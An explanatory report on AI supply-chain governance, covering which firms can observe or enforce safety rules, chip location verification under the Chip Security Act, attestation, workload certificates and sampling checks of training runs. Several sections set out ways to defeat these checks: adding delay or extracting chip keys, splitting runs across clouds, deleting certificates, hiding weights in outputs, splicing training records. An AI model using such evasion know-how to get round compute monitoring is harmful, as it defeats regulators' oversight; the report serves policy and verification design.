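# Which Layer of the AI Supply Chain Can Enforce Which Safety Property

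## The layers of the AI supply chain and what it means to enforce a property

The AI supply chain is the set of firms that together make and run an AI product. Most of these firms buy large parts of what they sell from other firms, which have bought parts of their own from someone else. This saves a lot of duplicated effort, but it complicates safety rules, because each rule has to fall on a particular firm. A government may want to know about every very large training run, and parents may want a chatbot to keep certain material from their children. A firm can enforce such a demand only if it can see the relevant facts and act on them.

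### One chatbot, four layers

A mobile-phone company might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions about bills and roaming charges. Four kinds of firm help provide it, and each occupies a layer, meaning a stage of the supply chain with its own controls.

At the chip layer, a company such as Nvidia designs the processors and a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan produces them. The buyer of this hardware is often a cloud provider, a firm that owns data centres and rents out computing power. The best known are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers use the computing time for two kinds of workload: training a model, which can take months, and running the trained model each time a user asks it something.

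The model developer, for example OpenAI or Anthropic, rents that computing time to train a model. Training produces the weights, the numbers that store everything the model has learned. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and change it. The developer can keep the weights and sell access, in which case the chatbot sends each message to a service the developer controls and gets a reply back. The developer can then inspect every message. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, in which case it may never learn that the chatbot exists.

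The last layer is the application developer, here a small software firm. It writes the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), connects the model to the billing records and sells the finished product to the phone company. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) places such firms at the boundary between AI systems and the public. They depend on suppliers the public never deals with, but they decide how people encounter the model and often add a safe mode or similar setting. An application built around one model's quirks is expensive to move to another model.

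Real chains are less tidy, and one company can occupy several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another firm's model, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer. The phone company's chatbot combines the last two, and the company's staff may understand very little of it.

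### Observing and enforcing

A safety property is a statement about an AI system or its use that should stay true, such as "this chip is not in a banned country". Observing a property means having access to the facts that show whether it holds. Enforcing it means being able to prevent or stop a violation, for example by having a server refuse a request. Forbidding the violation in the terms of service is not enough.

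*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty controls on models in use, makes a similar distinction. Monitoring produces evidence of what a system does, verification shows that the evidence is genuine, and enforcement intervenes. Fifteen of the twenty controls already rest on technology that large providers run commercially, but none was adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself.

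Lawyers arrive at much the same two conditions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation normally assumes a responsible person who both knows the risk and can control it. AI supply chains separate the two. The model developer knows how its model tends to fail and the professional user knows what it will be used for, but neither knows both. The firm between them, which adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, is often smaller and less technically able than the developer.

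Three questions therefore apply to any firm that somebody proposes to put in charge of a property:

- Does it see the fact on which the property depends?
- Can it act before the harm happens?
- Does its control survive when the product passes to another firm, or when the customer changes supplier?

The last is the easiest to overlook. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines a model whose developer had trained it to meet a fairness condition: given certain other facts about a person, the model's score must carry no further information about, say, that person's sex. A second firm then fine-tuned the model, training it further on its own data. This firm could undo the condition, though it then did less well on its other aims. Fairness is the worked example, but the authors expect other design choices to behave similarly. They also describe the reverse problem, in which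 a supplier changes its model and no adjustment by the customer can restore the old behaviour.

### Two properties at opposite ends of the chain

One example of a safety property is "no training run above a set size goes unreported". Regulators measure size in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, no longer in force, set one of 10<sup>26</sup>. A run's total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a hundred thousand chips pass the EU threshold in about three days and the former US threshold in about 29.

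A cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer used and for how long, and the chip's specifications give an upper limit on speed. Without reading the customer's code, the provider can use these figures to estimate the largest run the customer could have carried out. It can also intervene before a run finishes by withholding machines. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues to use cloud providers as record-keepers and enforcers in this way.

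But a cloud provider can measure only the computation that runs on its own machines. If a model developer splits a training run evenly between two clouds, each provider sees half the total, and if the developer owns its data centres, no cloud provider sees any of it. In both cases only the developer knows the total, and the rule is meant to catch developers who don't report it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposed remedy further up the chain, security hardware on the chips themselves that could show a model took less than a given amount of computation to train. Because the hardware is on the chip, this check would not depend on who runs the data centre.

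Even perfect enforcement of the reporting rule, at any layer, would miss a highly capable model that falls below the compute threshold. Ansari reports four ways to build such a model, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, enlarging one, or letting the model compute for longer when it answers. With the last method, a capability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup>.

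Whether an assistant meets the property "this assistant does not give sexual content to a child" depends on the content of its reply and the age of the reader. The chip maker knows neither. A model developer that sells access to its model has the text and can check it with a classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks some messages. It does not know the reader's age unless the chatbot sends it. If the application developer downloaded an open-weight model instead, the model developer has neither the text nor the age.

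The application developer is far better placed because it can check each reply before sending it. A filter outside the model also stays in place when the developer switches models, although somebody has to retest the combination. But the developer still may not know who is typing. The phone contract and the account may be in the name of a 46-year-old parent when the user is twelve. The simplest solution is to block sexual content for everyone, which replaces the property with a stricter one that depends only on the text. A phone company loses nothing by doing this, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant with adult users may not accept the restriction, in which case somebody has to establish each user's age.

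| Layer | Passes on | Sees of a training run's size | Sees of a child's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware | Chips sold, and to which buyer | Nothing |
| Cloud | Computing time | Chips and hours that its own customers rent | Machine use; the text only if it also hosts the model service |
| Model | Access or weights | The full figure | The text, if it sells access; not the age |
| Application | A finished product | Only what the model developer publishes | The text, and the age if it asks or infers it |

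The firm that can best observe one of the two properties can observe almost nothing about the other, so a single "responsible party" for AI safety would have to rely on someone else's claims about at least one of them.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) coined the term "accountability horizon" in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see what others do. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may know nothing. The chain can also change from one use to the next, since the data may take a different route each time.

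The chatbot's maker knows the phone company and the model developer. It may know which cloud the model runs on, but it probably does not know what data went into the model or what the developer did and did not test. The model developer has a customer with an account and a payment card, and may not know that a phone company is involved. *Position is Power* (2025) applies this idea of limited visibility to system prompts. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions that change the model's behaviour, and each sees only the ones it added. If the phone company adds an instruction never to refuse a customer, the model developer's safety team may learn of it only after something has gone wrong.

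To assess a system's risks, an assessor needs to know both how it was made and where it is in use. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm knows enough about both, or controls enough of both, to do this reliably. Hopkins and colleagues studied a firm that must explain an automated decision but can inspect only its own model, and so has to combine its suppliers' explanations with its own. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, a person who followed the combined explanation to get a different decision had to change more than was necessary. The simulated systems were very simple and the result concerns one family of explanations, but the findings give a reason to doubt that documents passed between firms can replace direct access.

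The parts of the supply chain a company can control differ from the parts it can see. Cobbe and colleagues observe that when a model runs on its developer's own service, the developer keeps its power over the model after the sale and can change the terms or withdraw the service. It can therefore switch off a chatbot it does not know exists. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, the application developer has no authority over the model developer. It can choose another model, negotiate the contract, or rely on any duties the law places on the model developer. Brown adds that small firms that serve the public may lack the access to fix a fault even after they find it, so reports of problems have to reach someone further up the chain who can fix them.

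The obvious remedy is for suppliers to verify who a buyer is before selling, a check known in banking as "know your customer". In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues found few checks, if any, on who was buying AI services or why. Ansari found that four large providers now tie requests to identified accounts, though this falls short of the checks that banks must make. Even a full check would let a supplier see only one or two steps further down the supply chain.

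### Who depends on whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) partly answers how many firms a rule at each layer would have to reach. The researchers began with 36 model providers and searched Google for news of deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. After they merged duplicate names and dropped rarely mentioned ones, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. They checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status.

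Five companies dominate the network of established business ties: Google (1,345 links), Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Amazon is next with 522. A separate score uses the direction of supply to rank firms from upstream to downstream. TSMC is furthest upstream, closely followed by other chip firms and data-centre companies such as Crusoe, while government bodies and corporate buyers such as Uber are furthest downstream.

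Cen and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each company's share of all links between companies, adding up the squares and dividing one by the sum. The result is the number of equally connected companies that would be just as concentrated. It is 18 for the 740 companies in chips and computing, about 28 for the 1,204 in models, and about 38 for the 559 in data. Across the whole network, the best-connected tenth of companies hold 80% of the links, and concentration has risen since late 2023 even as more companies have entered.

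These figures count reported relationships, not money or chips. The 36 starting names included Nvidia but not its rivals AMD and Intel, so part of Nvidia's lead reflects where the researchers looked. But they think revenue shares would probably show more concentration. It seems safe to accept the broad finding that a rule on hardware or large models can reach much of the activity through a few dozen firms.

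It is less clear whether those firms would enforce a rule against one another. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, with Microsoft's investment reported every month and a supply relationship in 39. Google and Anthropic appear together in 44 months, also through investment, supply and partnership. A cloud provider required to cut off a model developer for breaching a reporting rule could be cutting off a company it has invested in.

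The map also shows that a supplier can lose track of even a short chain. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, which put a second company between the model developer and the user. That link became public because journalists reported it. Cen (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on an early version of the project, said that confidentiality clauses in contracts hide many others. The map records the most links around the large model providers and fewer around firms further along the chain, such as the one that built the phone company's chatbot.

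## Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These rules depend on the safety property "this chip is not in a banned country", which the companies that design the chips are badly placed to check. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explained why to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The designer often sells to a server maker, and the servers may then pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching the final customer. Smugglers can divert the chips at any of these sales. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American officers have few chances to intercept them.

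The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking where exported chips are. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill.

### How the chips get to China

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to map other routes, including purchases by universities, and traces the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. Chips have also been smuggled to Russia, according to a Bloomberg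 report cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, which found that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went there through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner gives one estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Any higher figure comes from statistical models that depend on a guess about what share of the smuggling the known cases represent.

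Nvidia has changed its public position on chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling does happen, and blamed leaks in a "complicated and vast" supply chain. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that the company grew by selling to anyone without needing to know where its chips ended up.

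The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is responsible for finding out where exported chips end up. It relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional checks abroad. According to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but only those they already thought risky.

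### What the bill asks for

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The deadline was 180 days after enactment.

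The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year to act. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists three ways to comply: facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips.

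Commerce would choose among these methods, and the law requires only one. The result could therefore be either a worldwide network of timing servers or a form that a reseller signs once a year. The form would presumably not stop a reseller who relabels chips, since that reseller could sign it too.

In July 2026, supporters moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Politico, quoted in Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), who cites Bloomberg. The other two bills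 would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chip-making machines.

The Act is not yet law, but its chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December 2026. The location requirement will take effect only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

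### Measuring distance by delay

The most discussed kind of location signal relies on timing. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server records how long the exchange took. The signature is a form of attestation, a signed statement from a chip that an outsider can check. It shows that the reply came from this chip and not from another device closer to the server.

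Since the signal has to travel both ways, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the limit is 1,500 kilometres. The larger limit is safer to use because radio signals travel through air at almost that speed, and a smuggler with a radio link could pass a check that assumed fibre from more than 1,000 kilometres away.

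Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen, the Chinese technology hub, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore.

| Reply arrives after | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest the chip can be, at light speed in a vacuum | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
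| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

A fast reply rules out Shenzhen, but a slow one proves very little, because a chip in Malaysia on a congested network might also take 30 milliseconds. A chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the chip can appear farther from a landmark than it is but never nearer. Even a landmark close to China would not reliably detect a smuggled chip, because the smuggler could slow its replies until it appeared to be somewhere else. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but can't establish that it is in China.

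The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign its answer, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit at light speed. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres they check. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is small next to the value of the chips. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

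GPS is more precise, but its signals don't reach into data centres and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends the timing method for this reason. Two obvious attacks still work against it. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can put it in another device in Malaysia, which then responds in the chip's place. The other attack, which is much easier, is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A regulator would have to treat no response as a failed check, even though chips in storage and broken chips don't respond either.

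### "Potentially infeasible"

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking rules and called for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Newsroom America reports that Foster gave a different account in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. The congressman said that Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical details responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

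Researchers have also demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS research suggests the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the required key is already in the processors. If the chips had to be redesigned to add it, the original 180-day deadline would be unrealistic, because design changes usually take two or three years.

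In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia described it as "opt-in". The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and signal delay.

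On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", the newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. It gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of Tavenner's estimate of the number smuggled over two years. The requirement would also not apply to the shell companies Grunewald describes, which never set up a data centre.

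Given all this, it is hard to argue that the basic measurement is infeasible. Building a system that still works when the chip's owner is trying to defeat it is harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough assessment so far, concludes that location checks are possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns of serious shortcomings, which the debate has mostly overlooked.

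### Security, sales and licences to operate

Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would find and use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Transformer points out that neither the timing method nor the bill requires a kill switch or a backdoor. The method checks the chip's identity without revealing the data the chip is processing.

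The commercial worry is more plausible. Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and a foreign government that distrusts a tracked American chip might buy from Huawei, although Huawei is still far behind in quality and volume. Some customers may also find the checks a nuisance. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if that helped to get sales approved. Buyers who can't otherwise get the chips may accept tracking.

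Nvidia's objection has much more force against a stronger proposal, under which each chip would need a licence to operate. The licence would be a signed code, valid for a limited time or a limited amount of computing, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. The issuer would renew licences only for chips it could account for, so a smuggled chip would become useless within weeks or months even if nobody found it.

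Such a chip in effect contains a kill switch. The licence issuer could shut down an ally's data centre in a trade dispute, and anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers. An administrative failure could also stop computers that a hospital depends on. The Chip Security Act calls for much less than this.

### Inspections with notice

Commerce could choose inspections over signals, but Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill uses the word "periodic" where it should use "random." An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise.

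The criticism is sound, although preparing for an inspection is harder here than in the nuclear case. An operator who has diverted chips can't hide this by moving evidence off the site, because the inspector is looking for missing chips. The operator would have to borrow servers or set up convincing fakes, some weighing nearly two tonnes. An inspector who checks each chip's signed identity instead of just counting racks would catch both tricks. Unannounced visits would still be better, but they would need the agreement of the country where the data centre is.

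CSET compared inspections in person, by video and by post, as well as inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It judged that only physical inspections and timing checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. The researchers recommend timing checks as the routine method, with inspectors following up suspicious results.

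### What a location leaves out

A chip can pass every location check while being used in a way the export rules are meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a landmark in the same way in both cases.

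Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without moving them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department addressed this with a separate rule that requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has begun to ask neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips. Such a list might reveal a Chinese tenant if the neocloud is honest and the tenant uses its own name. It would not show what the tenant ran, because that would require the chip to produce evidence of its work.

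### Who acts on an alert

Location checks let someone observe a violation but don't stop it, so their value depends on who receives the alert and how they can respond.

CSET wants a single body to know where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and to report any that are missing. If each buyer reported on its own chips instead, a shell company would be responsible for reporting its own smuggling. The single body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would also have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. IAPS similarly recommends a central register of chips. Without one, a landmark in Singapore can show that a chip is nearby, but not whether the chip is supposed to be there.

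BIS would then have to investigate, with resources that Transformer describes as extremely constrained. If a million chips reported every month and one in a thousand failed the check for innocent reasons, BIS would have to sort through a thousand false alarms a month. Even so, a list of a thousand suspicious chips would be a much better starting point than a million chips whose locations are unknown.

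Once a chip is in China, the US can do little about it. American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data centre without permission. Prosecutors can charge the people who shipped the chip, if those people are within reach, and BIS can tighten the rules for the country it passed through, but neither step stops the chip from running.

Nvidia can also refuse to supply a customer again. It has reportedly made cloud providers in Southeast Asia join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The threat of being cut off is serious for a cloud provider that needs new chips every year, but it doesn't deter a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

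## Proposals for chips that prove what was run on them

A location check doesn't show what a chip is running, so researchers have proposed that chips also produce signed records of their workloads. Outsiders could use these chip-level records to check facts that only the model developer now knows, such as whether a training run stayed under the reporting threshold or whether the developer tested a model before release.

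Parts of such a system are already on sale, but chip makers built them to keep customers' secrets from the cloud provider.

### How attestation works

In a location check, the chip identifies itself by signing a random number. Fuller forms of attestation also identify the software, so a developer could use them to show a regulator that a server is running an approved testing program.

The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip at the factory. The chip signs with this key, which should never leave the chip. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, but the public key can't produce them.

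When the server starts, the hardware measures each piece of software as it loads. This means it computes the software's hash, a short string of digits that changes if even one character of the software changes. Many chips also have secure boot, which stops them from starting with system software that lacks an approved signature.

The regulator then sends a random number. The chip returns a report that contains this number, the chip's identity and the measurements, all signed with the secret key. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an earlier report, made when the server was running the approved program.

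Finally, the regulator compares the measurements with a list of approved values. If they match, and the key is still secret, a genuine chip has loaded the approved software.

Nvidia usually writes that list for its own chips. An American regulator might accept this, but a Chinese inspector probably would not, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about Huawei's list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI projects, suggests that inspectors approve the software instead of the chip maker. To check the hardware, inspectors could take a random sample of chips apart and scan them layer by layer under an electron microscope.

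### What Nvidia's chips offer now

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that shields the code and data inside it from the operating system, other users and, in principle, the machine's owner. Running work in such an environment is called confidential computing. A cloud customer first uses attestation to check that the environment is genuine, then sends encrypted data that only the hardware inside can decrypt.

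Nvidia introduced the feature on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and extended it in the Blackwell generation. Ansari's April 2026 survey of twenty hardware controls, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, described the feature's main limitation as its current lack of support for workloads spread over several GPUs (the processors used for AI). This was already out of date, because Nvidia had described a version for its Vera Rubin system that covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs, together with the ordinary processors and the links between them. Nvidia's attestation service checks the hardware, firmware, drivers and running workload against the company's reference values, and can work in a data centre with no internet connection. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has since gone into production.

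A rack is still small next to a frontier training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical figure. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 would fill about 1,400 racks. In the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia's speakers said they would discuss challenges including attesting dozens of processors and switches as a single system, as well as a method for connecting several such systems.

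Confidential computing also prevents cloud providers from seeing a customer's model or data, though they still know how many chips the customer rents and for how long. A regulator that relies on cloud providers to notice misuse therefore loses information as confidential computing spreads, unless customers agree to share attestation reports.

The same feature lets two parties who distrust each other run a test together. The developer supplies a model's weights and the regulator supplies test questions, both encrypted, and each side reads the testing program in advance. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the regulator can't copy the model and the developer can't train it on the questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology organisation.

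### Workload certificates

Measuring the software gives little information about the job, because the same training program can train a harmless model or a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose workload certificates, which are signed records of what the chips did with the software.

Certificates belong to the first of the paper's six "layers of verification", which are largely independent ways to check that a rule is being followed. The other five are devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The multiple layers are meant to ensure that a developer who defeats one would still have to get past the rest.

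To obtain a certificate, the developer declares each job as training or inference (running a finished model) when loading it, and states where in memory the weights and data will be. Secure boot guarantees that the chips are running system software that can check this declaration. For example, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights during training, so they should not do this in a job declared as inference. The software either makes these checks itself or logs the data for the inspectors to examine later. The chip then signs a certificate, which might state that a certain model came from certain code and data, or that it produced a piece of text. A limited version of this already exists as open-source software.

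The software has to observe the job while it runs, because a developer could hide a forbidden model's weights inside an innocent-looking output file. Baker and colleagues list detecting weights hidden this way as an open problem.

A developer could also delete an inconvenient certificate. One remedy is an on-chip counter that can only go up, so that a missing certificate leaves a gap in the numbers. Another is to compare the computing time on the certificates with the total the chips could have supplied. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates account for 90% of them, the missing tenth is equivalent to 10,000 chips working all month. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, that is about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold. The accounting would therefore have to be much more accurate, even though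 every large data centre has some idle and broken chips.

### Re-running a sample

If the inspectors don't fully trust the chips, they can check the log by repeating part of the run. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. The inspectors choose some segments at random, start from the saved weights, repeat the steps with the same data and compare the results.

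Suppose the developer has falsified 300 segments and the inspectors re-run 1% of all segments. Each falsified segment has a 99% chance of escaping. If the run is long enough to treat the draws as independent, the chance that all 300 escape is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

| Falsified segments | Chance of catching at least one when 1% are re-run |
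|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

Inspectors can also fix the number of checks in advance. If a share *s* of the run is false and inspectors re-run *k* segments, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When a tenth of the run is false, ten checks give about a 65% chance of detection and 29 give 95%. The 65% figure matches an example in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) with 1,000 blocks of computation. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, but it rises as the false share shrinks. If only one segment in a thousand is false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

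Sampling is thus a good way to confirm that a run was roughly the size and kind the developer declared, but it could easily miss a small amount of forbidden training data, which may be enough to break the rule.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer publishes a hash of the saved weights at regular points during the run. The system then draws the segments using random numbers generated after the hash is published. It was tested on 2,700 training runs of three small neural networks, some honest and some with tampered or invented results. It rejected at most 4.4% of the honest runs for any of the networks. Statistical tests alone could not identify invented runs that copied the statistics of real training, so the system had to re-run segments to catch them.

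The tested networks had at most 500,000 parameters, and the largest open-weight models have more than a million times as many. The full method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the checker trained a reference model for the statistical tests. No regulator could do that for a frontier model. The re-running took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, and that part might be practical at scale.

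Re-running only shows that the declared steps lead to the declared results, and a cheat may be able to construct steps that do. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers produced passing records for less than the cost of honest training. One trick is to join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join is then false, so checking 1% of the segments has a 1% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues recommend putting the training data in a random order and running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights. But the order can't be randomised when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning. The known defences are also rules of thumb, so someone may find a way around them.

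Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors working in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side supply and guard the computers while the developer's side controls everything that leaves the building.

### FlexHEG

AI chips have to be fast, and their makers release new ones often, which leaves less room for security. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would move the checking to a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, and all data and instructions to and from the AI chip would have to pass through that processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends an open-source design that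 anyone can examine. If sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, they trigger the erasure of the secret key that the device needs to sign claims. The owner could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip.

The guarantee processor could record how many operations a job used and which data it read. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties, such as two rival governments, could each supply one.

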